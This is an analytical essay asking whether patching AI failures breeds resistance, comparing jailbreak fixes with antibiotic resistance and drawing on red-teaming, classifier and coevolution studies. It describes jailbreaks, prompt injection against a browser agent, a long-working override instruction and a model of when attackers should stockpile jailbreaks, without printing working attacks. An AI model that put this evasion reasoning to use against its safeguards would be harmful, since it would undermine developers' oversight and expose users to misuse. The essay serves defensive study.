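# Does Patching AI Failures Breed New Ones? Safety Fixes and the Evolution of Resistance

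## How AI failures are patched and how resistance evolves

In AI safety, a patch is a change that a developer makes to a deployed AI system to stop a known failure. The failure may be a dangerous answer, an action that no user asked for, or an irritating habit. The patch may be more training, a filter or a new rule. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, patch them constantly, but people keep finding new failures.

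Medicine and farming have a similar cycle. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in an infection, but the resistant ones survive and multiply, making the next infection harder to treat. Insecticides select for resistant insects in the same way. If patches act on AI failures as antibiotics act on bacteria, each fix leaves developers with failures that are harder to fix than the last. Otherwise, successive fixes may make AI systems safer.

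Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers aim each fix at one attack mechanism and leave similar ones open, so attackers can get around it with little effort. By contrast, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "compounding cycle" in which repeated fixes make attacks harder and costlier, although OpenAI still expects attackers to keep adapting.

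### Jailbreaks, success rates and false positives

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a bookshop forbids its website's assistant to reveal how any detective novel ends, and a customer finds a wording that gets it to reveal one ending. That wording is a jailbreak. If it also works on most of the shop's other detective novels, it is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

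Sources differ on how wide the range must be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, requires success on a majority of the target questions within one subject. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the word to added text that works on many different requests, even in unrelated subjects.

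The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result, under a stated rule for what counts. If the shop's staff try 200 times to get the assistant to reveal an ending, and 30 of its answers name the murderer, the rate is 15% under a rule that counts any answer naming the murderer. If the answer must also explain the motive, perhaps only 12 attempts count, and the rate falls to 6% although the assistant has not changed. If the staff instead make ten tries per novel and count a success when any of them names the murderer, the rate per novel is 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80%, assuming independent tries that each succeed 15% of the time.

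Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities, as if a medical trial set three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. They treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has meaning only once we specify what counts as success, which requests the attackers draw on and what conditions they work under. A developer who reports that a patch cut the rate from 40% to 10% has therefore shown little unless all three stayed the same.

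Safeguards also sometimes block harmless requests, which are called false positives. For example, the bookshop's assistant might refuse to tell a customer how many chapters a novel has. Developers often track the share of ordinary traffic that a safeguard blocks, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this share from 0.38% in an earlier system to 0.05%. At a million requests a day, that would cut blocked requests from 3,800 to 500.

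### One patch from report to release

One patch cycle from the summer of 2026 is documented almost step by step. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, with safeguards to keep the model's hacking ability out of general use. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed.

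Developers learn of failures from outside reports and from red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system to find its failures before others do. OpenAI has trained a model to attack its own browser agent, and this model found strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports. Outsiders often lack a good way to report failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. They add that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of the problem. The public record of patches therefore depends partly on who had a way to report failures.

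The next step is to reproduce the failure. Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to its strongest models.

The next step is grading the jailbreak's severity, and the parties disagreed about it. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The government had thought it serious enough for export controls, and CNAS described the severity as still contested on June 26. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how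 many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Grades can therefore rise or fall while the attacks stay the same, so a change in grades doesn't necessarily mean that failures are getting worse or better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers mostly grade their own failures and have a reason to grade them low.

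To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to a weaker model and notifies the user. In testing, the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. However, the 99% figure covers only the reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier stops others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack testers discover into an automated test that each later version must pass. These tests keep known failures from returning but don't find new ones.

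Access returned on July 1, nineteen days after the suspension. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Other fixes have been faster. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that government testers had found in its ChatGPT Agent.

### What each kind of fix changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Retraining adjusts them again so that the model handles a known attack correctly. The main weakness of OpenAI's browser agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to read. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it was failing to resist and shipped the new version to all users. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, retraining can also change behaviour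 that the developer meant to leave alone.

Retraining a safety classifier can tighten or loosen what an AI system allows without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened this restriction. Staff rewrote the rules on what the classifier should allow and block, consulted experts, generated new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

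Filters are cruder and remove whatever matches a fixed criterion, such as a list of words, from requests, answers or the next model's training data. The quickest fix is to add a rule to the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The rule does not change the model's weights or filter its requests and answers, and it stops working once somebody deletes it.

OpenAI used several of these on a harmless failure. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The company traced the habit to a fault in training, removed the cause and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit. OpenAI suppressed it by adding a rule against goblins to the model's instructions in Codex, its coding tool.

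### The four ingredients of resistance

*From Petri Dishes to Patients to Populations* (Souque, González Ojeda and Baym, 2024) defines antibiotic resistance as the heritable ability of bacteria to survive exposure to an antibiotic. Its evolution requires variation, meaning some bacteria survive the drug better than others, and inheritance, meaning survivors pass the trait on. Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cell and can also pick them up from unrelated neighbours. The drug creates selection pressure, a condition under which some variants survive or spread more than others.

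The last ingredient, fitness cost, works against resistance. It is the growth or survival a resistant organism loses when the drug is absent. If the cost is large, susceptible bacteria become more common again once treatment stops. Farmers rely on a similar effect when they leave refuges, untreated areas where susceptible insects survive and dilute resistance. But Souque and colleagues describe compensatory mutations, further genetic changes that can remove the cost by restoring a resistant strain's growth while it keeps its resistance.

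All four occur in intensive care patients. *Mixed strain pathogen populations accelerate the evolution of antibiotic resistance in patients* (Diaz Caballero, Wheatley and colleagues, 2023) studied 35 patients who carried *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital lung infections. Twelve of them carried more than one strain. The researchers had samples from before and after effective antibiotic treatment for thirteen patients, six with mixed strains and seven with a single strain. Resistance rose about 20% more in the mixed group. Among the mixed-strain patients whose multidrug resistance rose, more than 90% of the rise came from resistant strains replacing susceptible ones, and new mutations contributed little.

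There were only five such patients. In three, the resistant strain appeared in samples taken before treatment, and in a fourth, genetic evidence suggested that it was also present beforehand. The fifth case was unclear. The resistant bacteria also grew more slowly than neighbouring bacteria in a drug-free culture. This slower growth is the fitness cost, although genes unrelated to resistance may explain part of it.

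Selection usually works by spreading variants that already exist. The classic evidence dates from 1943, when Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück exposed bacteria to a virus that killed most of them. As Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain in *Historical Highlight*, if contact with the virus caused resistance, separate small cultures should each end up with a similar number of resistant cells. If resistance arose by chance beforehand, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves hundreds of resistant descendants and a late one leaves a handful. The numbers did vary widely, with a variance of 40.8 to 3,498 across small cultures, compared with 3.8 to 27 for repeated samples from a single large culture.

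Useful mutations also arise quickly in bacteria. A given position in the genome mutates at a rate of at least about 10<sup>−10</sup> per generation, and an infection can contain about 10<sup>10</sup> cells, so any particular single mutation is likely to appear about once per generation. In combination therapy, which uses several drugs at once, bacteria must resist all of the drugs to survive.

### What might adapt in AI

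Two things could correspond to the bacteria in this analogy. One is the attackers' stock of methods. People invent and vary jailbreaks (variation), copy and revise one another's (inheritance), and drop those that a patch has stopped (selection pressure). Jailbreaks may also have something like a fitness cost. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks of the kind that had evaded an older classifier, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%, so an attacker who gets through may receive a worse answer. The parallel is loose, because a resistant bacterium bears its fitness cost everywhere, while an attacker can save such a method for cases where a safeguard requires it. A method that stops working can also remain on a website until a later model proves vulnerable to it.

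The other candidate is the model's own behaviour during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many different answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The goblins spread this way. One scoring rule, which OpenAI had written to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, gave higher marks to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them. The habit also grew in answers without the personality, and some of the model's own answers containing creature words went into later training data, which gave the habit a second route of inheritance. The episode shows variation, inheritance and selection operating inside a model, but it does not show a fix breeding resistance, because nobody was patching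 anything when it started.

Whether attackers' methods, the model's behaviour or both can adapt depends partly on the fix. A classifier, a request filter or a rule in the instructions leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it puts pressure on attackers' methods. Retraining also puts pressure on the model's behaviour.

### Four possible outcomes

After a patch, the search for failures can go in four directions:

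- Depletion: fixes use up the failures that people can find, so the next one takes longer. Anthropic's testers took 27 hours on average to find each of four universal jailbreaks for an older classifier system, and 100 hours to find the only one for its successor.
- Displacement: attackers move to another failure that existed before the fix. The bookshop blocks one wording, and customers turn to a second that would have worked all along.
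- Regression: a change that fixes one behaviour makes another worse. The new Fable 5 classifier stopped the reported technique and blocked more harmless coding requests.
- Escalation: a fix leads to attacks or failures that are stronger than those it removed. Customers rework the blocked wording, which had opened a single novel, until it opens every novel in the shop.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the list. The 100 hours in the depletion example come from a single jailbreak, and the successor system had received about a third as many test queries as the older one. The successor's rate of serious failures per query was roughly half the older system's. A later, cheaper version kept that lower rate, but testers needed only 33 hours on average to find its serious failures.

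Displacement and escalation are easy to confuse because a new attack appears after a fix in both. The difference is that in displacement, the new attack would also have worked before the fix. A time-shift test can tell them apart by setting attackers from one round against defenders from earlier and later rounds. By the same standard, most of what happened in the *Pseudomonas* patients looks like displacement, since most of the strains that took over were present before the drug.

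The outcomes can also occur together. One patch may remove the easy failures in an attack family (a group of jailbreaks that share one method), while attackers move to another family and more of ordinary users' harmless requests are blocked.

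## Theory: what must be true for patching to breed resistance

### The arithmetic of selection

Biologists describe selection with a short equation. Let p be the resistant share of a population, and let w<sub>R</sub> and w<sub>S</sub> be the average numbers of descendants that a resistant and a susceptible organism leave in the next generation. The resistant share then becomes:

p′ = p·w<sub>R</sub> / (p·w<sub>R</sub> + (1 − p)·w<sub>S</sub>)

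The equation is easier to use with odds, the number of resistant organisms for each susceptible one. Each generation multiplies the odds by w<sub>R</sub>/w<sub>S</sub>. If one organism in a million is resistant and treatment kills 90% of the susceptible ones in each generation, the odds rise tenfold each time. After three generations about one organism in a thousand is resistant, and after six about half are.

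If treatment stops and resistant organisms leave 20% fewer offspring than susceptible ones, the odds of resistant to susceptible organisms are multiplied by 0.8 each generation. Returning from even odds to one in a million then takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.25), or about 62 generations. If they leave only 5% fewer offspring, it takes about 269, and if compensatory mutations have removed the disadvantage, the resistant share never falls. This may be one reason why, as Souque and colleagues note, cutting antibiotic use often fails to make resistance less common.

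The equation describes the resistant share of a population, not the population's size. Suppose an infection starts with a million susceptible bacteria and one resistant one, and none of them reproduces between treatments. After six rounds of treatment, about one of each is left. The resistant share has risen from one in a million to a half, but the infection is almost gone, and the patient is in danger when the survivors multiply.

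Similarly, suppose 99% of attempts to extract an ending from the bookshop's assistant use one wording and 1% use a second. A patch stops 90% of attempts with the first wording but none with the second. If customers repeat each wording in proportion to its success, the ratio of second-wording to first-wording attempts goes from 1:99 to 10:99 to 100:99. After two rounds, the second wording accounts for about half of all attempts, although it works no better than before the patch.

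Selection in this weak sense follows almost any incomplete patch, because it needs only a method that the patch misses and people who repeat what works. The worry about AI is the stronger claim that each fix leaves developers with failures that are harder to fix. For that to happen, either the surviving methods must be harder to stop than the blocked ones, or the patch must lead attackers to develop methods that are.

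### Where attackers differ from bacteria

Attackers can study a new safeguard and design a method to beat it. In the equation, by contrast, a resistant share of zero stays at zero under any treatment, because selection can only spread variants that already exist. Antibiotics can also create variation in bacteria, as well as select from it. *Resistance potentiators* (MacLean, Mulkern and Shaw, 2026) describes how the drugs damage cells and trigger stress responses that raise the mutation rate. Norfloxacin raises the mutation rate of *E. coli* about tenfold, according to Souque and colleagues. But these mutations fall at random across the genome, while an attacker can make informed guesses.

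Attackers can design new methods deliberately, which speeds up adaptation but also makes it harder to blame the patch. People who enjoy breaking models, or profit from it, would keep improving their methods even if developers fixed nothing. To show that a patch caused an improvement, researchers would need to compare attackers working on the patched system with similar attackers who spent the same time on an unpatched one.

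Bacteria and attackers can both copy what works from one another. Bacteria exchange plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can carry resistance to several drugs at once, and these transfers can be several orders of magnitude more frequent than mutations. Attackers also copy whole methods, and they can choose which parts to combine. Williams-King and colleagues point out that bloggers keep lists of working jailbreaks and that a second language model can generate variations automatically. This means one discovery can reach many attackers without any of them repeating the search.

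Unlike a susceptible bacterium, a blocked attacker survives and can try again, knowing one method that fails. A patch therefore reduces the number of people searching for a working method only if some of them give up. Attackers also adapt faster than bacteria because they can switch immediately to a method that still works, instead of waiting six generations for it to spread.

An unused jailbreak saved in a text file takes no effort to keep and does not undergo anything like the 62-generation decline. Attackers with saved jailbreaks can respond faster when the defence changes, but the latest patch did not breed the old jailbreaks they bring back.

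Most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses older than the patch, which is the biggest problem for the claim that patching breeds resistance. Developers usually add safety training after a model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and Williams-King and colleagues argue that the model can act on far more inputs than this training can cover. They cite a short, widely known instruction that could override developers' instructions in OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. While it worked, attackers had little need for anything more sophisticated. When a developer closes one such gap and attackers turn to another, the patch has displaced their attacks.

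### Time-shift tests, arms races and cycles

When biologists compare only present-day bacteria with present-day phages, the viruses that infect them, they can miss how much either side has changed. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that each new adaptation on one side may cancel one on the other, so infection rates barely move while both sides evolve. Similarly, an attack success rate of 20% on three successive AI releases could mean that neither attacks nor defenses improved, or that both improved a great deal.

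A time-shift test separates these cases by holding one side fixed. *Special Issue: Coevolution* describes an experiment in which researchers grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage for several weeks and froze samples every two days. They then thawed the samples and tested bacteria from each date against phages from two steps earlier, the same step and two steps later. In nearly all cases, the later phages infected the bacteria best and the earlier ones worst.

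*Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) used such results to distinguish two patterns. In an arms race, both sides accumulate gains, so phages from later dates infect more of the bacteria from any given date. Buckling and Rainey found this pattern in 2002 across fairly long intervals. According to *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a 2025 review, evolved phages in an arms race can still infect ancestral bacteria, and evolved bacteria still resist ancestral phages.

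The other pattern is cycling, which biologists call fluctuating selection. Parasites adapt to whichever hosts are common, those hosts become rare, and old types return. Gandon and colleagues give the example of *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans whose dormant stages survive in pond mud along with their bacterial parasites. Researchers revived samples covering about 30 years and found that parasites infected hosts of their own time better than earlier or later ones. In an arms race, the latest parasites would have been the best at infecting every generation of hosts.

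The patterns look alike over short intervals. In Gandon and colleagues' simplest model of cycling, host and parasite types rise and fall in waves of length T, with the parasites slightly behind. If the waves have amplitudes A and A′, and the parasites lag by an angle C, the average success of parasites sampled a time D after their hosts is:

W(D) = ½ + A·A′·cos(C − 2πD/T)

With both amplitudes at 0.3 and a lag of an eighth of a cycle, parasites from an eighth of a cycle before their hosts succeed 50% of the time, parasites from the same date 56%, and parasites from an eighth of a cycle later 59%. Success falls to 44% for parasites from half a cycle later and returns to 56% for those from a full cycle later. Someone who sampled only the first three dates would therefore mistake the cycle for an arms race.

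Arms races can also turn into cycles. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) found that *P. fluorescens* and its phage raced at first, but over longer periods the race slowed and cycling became more important. It attributed the slowdown to a growing loss of fitness among generalists, which are bacteria that resist many phages and phages that infect many bacteria. The experiment ran for sixty rounds, according to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review. Cycling also occurs in nature. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes phages on horse chestnut leaves that infected bacteria from the recent past best and did worse on bacteria from four months earlier.

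In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found that more nutrients moved bacteria and viruses away from cycling. If that carries over to AI, cycling should be less common where both attackers and defenders have the resources for general methods, but attackers' budgets are only loosely comparable to nutrients in a flask.

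Developers can run time-shift tests more cleanly than biologists because saved model weights and attack text don't change over time. In an arms race, the newest model should resist all old attacks, and the newest attacks should work on every old model. In cycling, the newest model should be vulnerable to some attacks that an earlier version stopped.

Cycling could arise if developers train only against the latest threat. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) warns that a defender trained on the current best attack can overfit to it and stay fragile against others. False positives might be the drawback of a generalist defense. A safeguard that stops every known attack may block so many harmless requests that its developer loosens it, which could let old attacks work again.

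### What each outcome predicts

After a patch, the most useful check is whether a new attack also works on the unpatched model. Suppose the bookshop's patch cuts the first wording's success rate from 30% to 2%, and customers then find a second wording that succeeds 30% of the time. The staff test the second wording on a saved copy of the old assistant.

If the second wording also succeeds 30% of the time on the old assistant, the weakness was already present and just as serious, so this is displacement. If it succeeds 60% of the time there, customers have found a stronger attack than the one they lost. The weakness predates the patch, but the patch may have prompted the search that uncovered it, which would make this escalation. If the wording never works on the old assistant, the patch probably created a new weakness. That would be a regression if customers' existing wordings already exploited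 it, and escalation if they built a stronger attack around the patch.

A new attack that works on the old model doesn't rule out escalation, because in an arms race new attacks usually beat old defenses. Testers also need to compare the old and new attacks on the same model and measure how long the new one took to find.

| Outcome | Time to find the next failure | The new attack on the old model | Further evidence |
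|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Rises | Usually works | Testers who never saw the earlier attacks also need longer |
| Displacement | Changes little | Works about as well as on the patched model | On the old model, it is no stronger than the blocked attack |
| Regression | May fall | Works less well or fails | Requests or attacks that predate the patch get worse results |
| Escalation | May rise or fall | Beats the blocked attack, or fails because it exploits the patch | Similar attackers who faced no patch improve less |

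Testers should compare the patched model with the same model without the patch, not with last year's release. A weaker model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it lacks the knowledge, and testers could mistake that for safety. Search times are also hard to compare, because better tools can shorten the search even as failures become scarcer. The comparison would be fairer if two teams used the same tools, with one team working on each version.

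### When attackers save a jailbreak

These tests assume that attackers use the methods they have. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that some may hold back their strongest jailbreaks until more capable models arrive. If so, a burst of strong attacks after a patch could look like resistance even though attackers had the methods before the patch.

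The essay models an attacker who owns one jailbreak and chooses how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every h months. Meanwhile its value grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting is therefore:

U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ)·2<sup>−Δ/h</sup>

As the attacker waits, the jailbreak's value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) a month, while its chance of surviving falls at a rate of (ln 2)/h a month. The best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, where the two rates are equal, or zero if that is negative.

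The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's measurements of how quickly models were becoming able to complete longer tasks. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and, if it does, is worth four times as much, so waiting yields about 1.9 times the value of immediate use. With a half-life of 6 months, the best delay drops to just over 4 months. If the half-life is below about 3 months, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

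Fast patching would therefore seem to discourage stockpiling, but that depends on whether the patches also block jailbreaks that nobody has used yet, since the half-life in this model is that of an unused jailbreak. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, distinguish two quantities in their analysis of secret software flaws. Persistence is the chance that an attacker's method lasts another period if unused, and Stealth is the chance that it lasts if used. Low Persistence favours using the method now, while low Stealth favours waiting for an occasion important enough to justify losing it.

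In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain this year. If Persistence and Stealth are both 0.8, the attacker should use the method whatever the roll. If Stealth falls to 0.1, the attacker should wait for a 3 or higher. A developer who quickly patches each jailbreak after its first use lowers Stealth and so may encourage stockpiling. To make attackers use their methods sooner, developers have to shorten the life of jailbreaks they haven't yet seen, by fixing whole attack families or by having red teams find the same methods first.

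The essay's result also depends on how value grows. If value doubled along with capability instead of rising by a fixed amount, the attacker would wait indefinitely whenever the half-life exceeded 4.3 months. If value stopped growing, the attacker would gain nothing by waiting. Adding Axelrod and Iliev's 10% yearly discount cuts the delay from 13 months to about 11. Axelrod and Iliev also conclude that criminals with steady stakes, such as those who exploit stolen card details, should use a method as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Stockpiling makes more sense for patient, well-funded groups. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some are already stockpiling, but doesn't claim direct evidence.

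The half-life is the hardest quantity to estimate. The essay cites an estimated median of about five years for how long software flaws stay secret, which would put the best delay near seven years. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* reports a finding from the think tank RAND that outsiders discovered only 5.7% of such flaws in a year. If rediscovery were the only danger, that rate would imply a half-life of about 12 years.

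Jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because they take less effort to find and must also keep working when the model changes. During a 13-month wait, capability doubles three times. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) found that automated attacks succeed much less often once the target model is more capable than the attacking one, which casts doubt on the assumption that saved methods will keep working. But according to the essay, very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models.

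### Can single fixes exhaust a class of flaws?

Williams-King and colleagues base their case against patching jailbreaks one at a time on the history of software security. Their main example is memory safety. In languages such as C and C++, a small programming error can let an attacker's data overwrite parts of memory that control the program. These errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of defences. Programmers can avoid them by using a language that rules them out, or by proving mathematically that the code is free of them, which takes a great deal of work.

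The researchers think language models have a similar flaw. A model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream, with no strict boundary between them, so anything a user writes can act as a command. Patching one harmful command leaves that design in place. Attacks are also easier to make than defences. Some 9,000 papers on image classifiers, which attackers fool with tiny changes to a picture, had not produced a satisfactory long-term defence. Williams-King and colleagues therefore predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled designs, such as strict separation of instructions from data or separate checks that can prove an action safe. They concede that the most important things to prove involve human intentions, which are hard to formalise.

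The best reply is that patching can work without removing the whole class of flaws, provided there are few enough of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that when flaws are sparse, each fix removes one an attacker might have used, but when they are plentiful, defenders and attackers mostly find different ones, so fixing some barely slows the attackers. For example, if a developer fixes 50 of a program's 100 equally findable flaws, an attacker who had already found one at random has a 50% chance of losing it. If the program has 100,000 flaws, the same 50 fixes reduce that chance to 0.05%.

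The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If two teams find 40 flaws each and 20 are the same, the total is about 40 × 40/20, or 80. If only one is the same, the total is about 1,600. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When some are easier, both teams tend to find those, and the estimate comes out too low.

Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Fixing the easy flaws can therefore help more than one would expect from the total number, and Schneier expected the largest gains from tools that remove whole classes of flaws. Geer (2014), in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, was more hopeful about fixing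 individual flaws. He proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market and publish it, which would empty adversaries' stockpiles if flaws were sparse or "merely numerous". He accepted that if flaws were dense, the plan would only raise costs.

AI has strengthened the case for depletion in software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that this technology favours defenders, as long as they can get patches to users quickly. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* reaches a similar conclusion for the long run but expects slow patching to make 2026 and 2027 difficult. By contrast, *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023)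 argues that any modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered flaws.

Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile these views. Intensive work can make one product safer, but people keep writing new code with new flaws. A new AI model may resemble new code, since training changes its weights and can introduce weaknesses that earlier patches never addressed. A developer could therefore greatly reduce the failures in one model and still face new ones in the next.

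Jailbreaks are also harder to count than software flaws. A software flaw usually has a location in the code, and a correct fix removes it. A jailbreak is language that people can reword almost without limit. If a few underlying weaknesses account for most jailbreaks, and patches fix those weaknesses, developers can exhaust the supply. If each patch covers only wordings close to its training examples, the supply is practically endless, and the prediction by Williams-King and colleagues is likely to hold. Defensive work can still slow attackers. In FAR.AI's *State of Jailbreaks*, testers had broken every model they tried, but one took more than seven hours.

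## Experiments on how much a single patch covers

Patching can exhaust an AI system's failures only if each patch stops more than the attack that prompted it. Researchers test this by training a safeguard on a few known attacks and then testing it on others. In an early test, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that one example could be enough to stop most attacks in the same family. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how far the protection extends to other families.

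### One example per attack family

Peng and colleagues proposed that developers stop looking for a safeguard that resists every jailbreak, and instead spot new jailbreaks quickly and block the whole family. They tried this with six published jailbreak strategies and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and smaller models from Meta and Mistral. A safety classifier read each request before the model did. The researchers took one successful jailbreak per strategy and used it to patch the system in five different ways:

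- writing text patterns and blocking any request that matched one
- retraining the safety classifier
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the requests
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new request
- adding a reminder of the model's principles to the end of each request

All five methods start by turning one example into many. A language model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes new versions aimed at other forbidden requests. If a customer had tricked the bookshop's assistant into revealing one ending, the staff would have a second model adapt the same trick to hundreds of other novels. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, then retrained the classifier on the results mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. Because the variants share a method but differ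 in subject, the classifier can learn to recognise the method instead of memorising one message.

The number of variants made a large difference. When the researchers retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. The quality of the model writing the variants mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

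Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods. It cut attack success by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on unseen variants of those strategies. Text patterns also cut success more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants.

All five patches made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase "minimal" for the retrained classifier, whose blocking threshold they had set to keep refusals on the training data at their old level. However, the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection, so refusals could rise more on other traffic.

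### What counts as an unseen variant

The researchers defined the unseen variants in advance as fixed changes to each strategy. Nobody reworked the attacks to get past the patched classifier after studying what it blocked. The 15-fold reduction therefore applies to attackers who make a predictable change to a known method. Adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often, as they have against many published defences. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer generates its patches may be able to exploit the process.

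The training data also included an example of every strategy in the test. The experiment is good evidence that a patch can reduce the number of working attacks in the family it targets, but attackers could move to a family missing from the classifier's training data.

Rapid patching also depends on developers noticing successful jailbreaks quickly. Peng and colleagues think it suits misuse that takes many exchanges with a model, because the developer can step in before much harm is done. It offers less protection when a single answer could cause serious damage.

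### Patches against real traffic

Two later studies used requests from real users. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4% to 0.3%, while the retrained detector blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector was trained each week on requests it had labelled itself, so it needed no new human labels. This works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. For abrupt changes, the researchers built a second method that checks whether a suspected jailbreak also gets the model to answer other forbidden requests. It caught some attacks that the retrained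 detector had missed.

The researchers built the detector after the attacks in this dataset took place, so the attackers could not have been adapting to it. Jailbreaks can therefore change in ways that make a safeguard less effective even when it exerts no selection pressure on them, although these attackers may have been responding to patches in the chatbots they used. A decline in a safeguard's effectiveness over time is not enough to show that the safeguard bred resistance.

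Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a safety classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor had deployed to customers. Between April and June 2026, they patched it against six threats it was missing, one at a time. Three were new jailbreak techniques, and three were harmful subjects that its training had not covered. They tested every version on all six threats, so their results show how much each patch helped against threats that had not yet been patched.

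The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A classifier scores high only if it catches most harmful requests and blocks few harmless ones.

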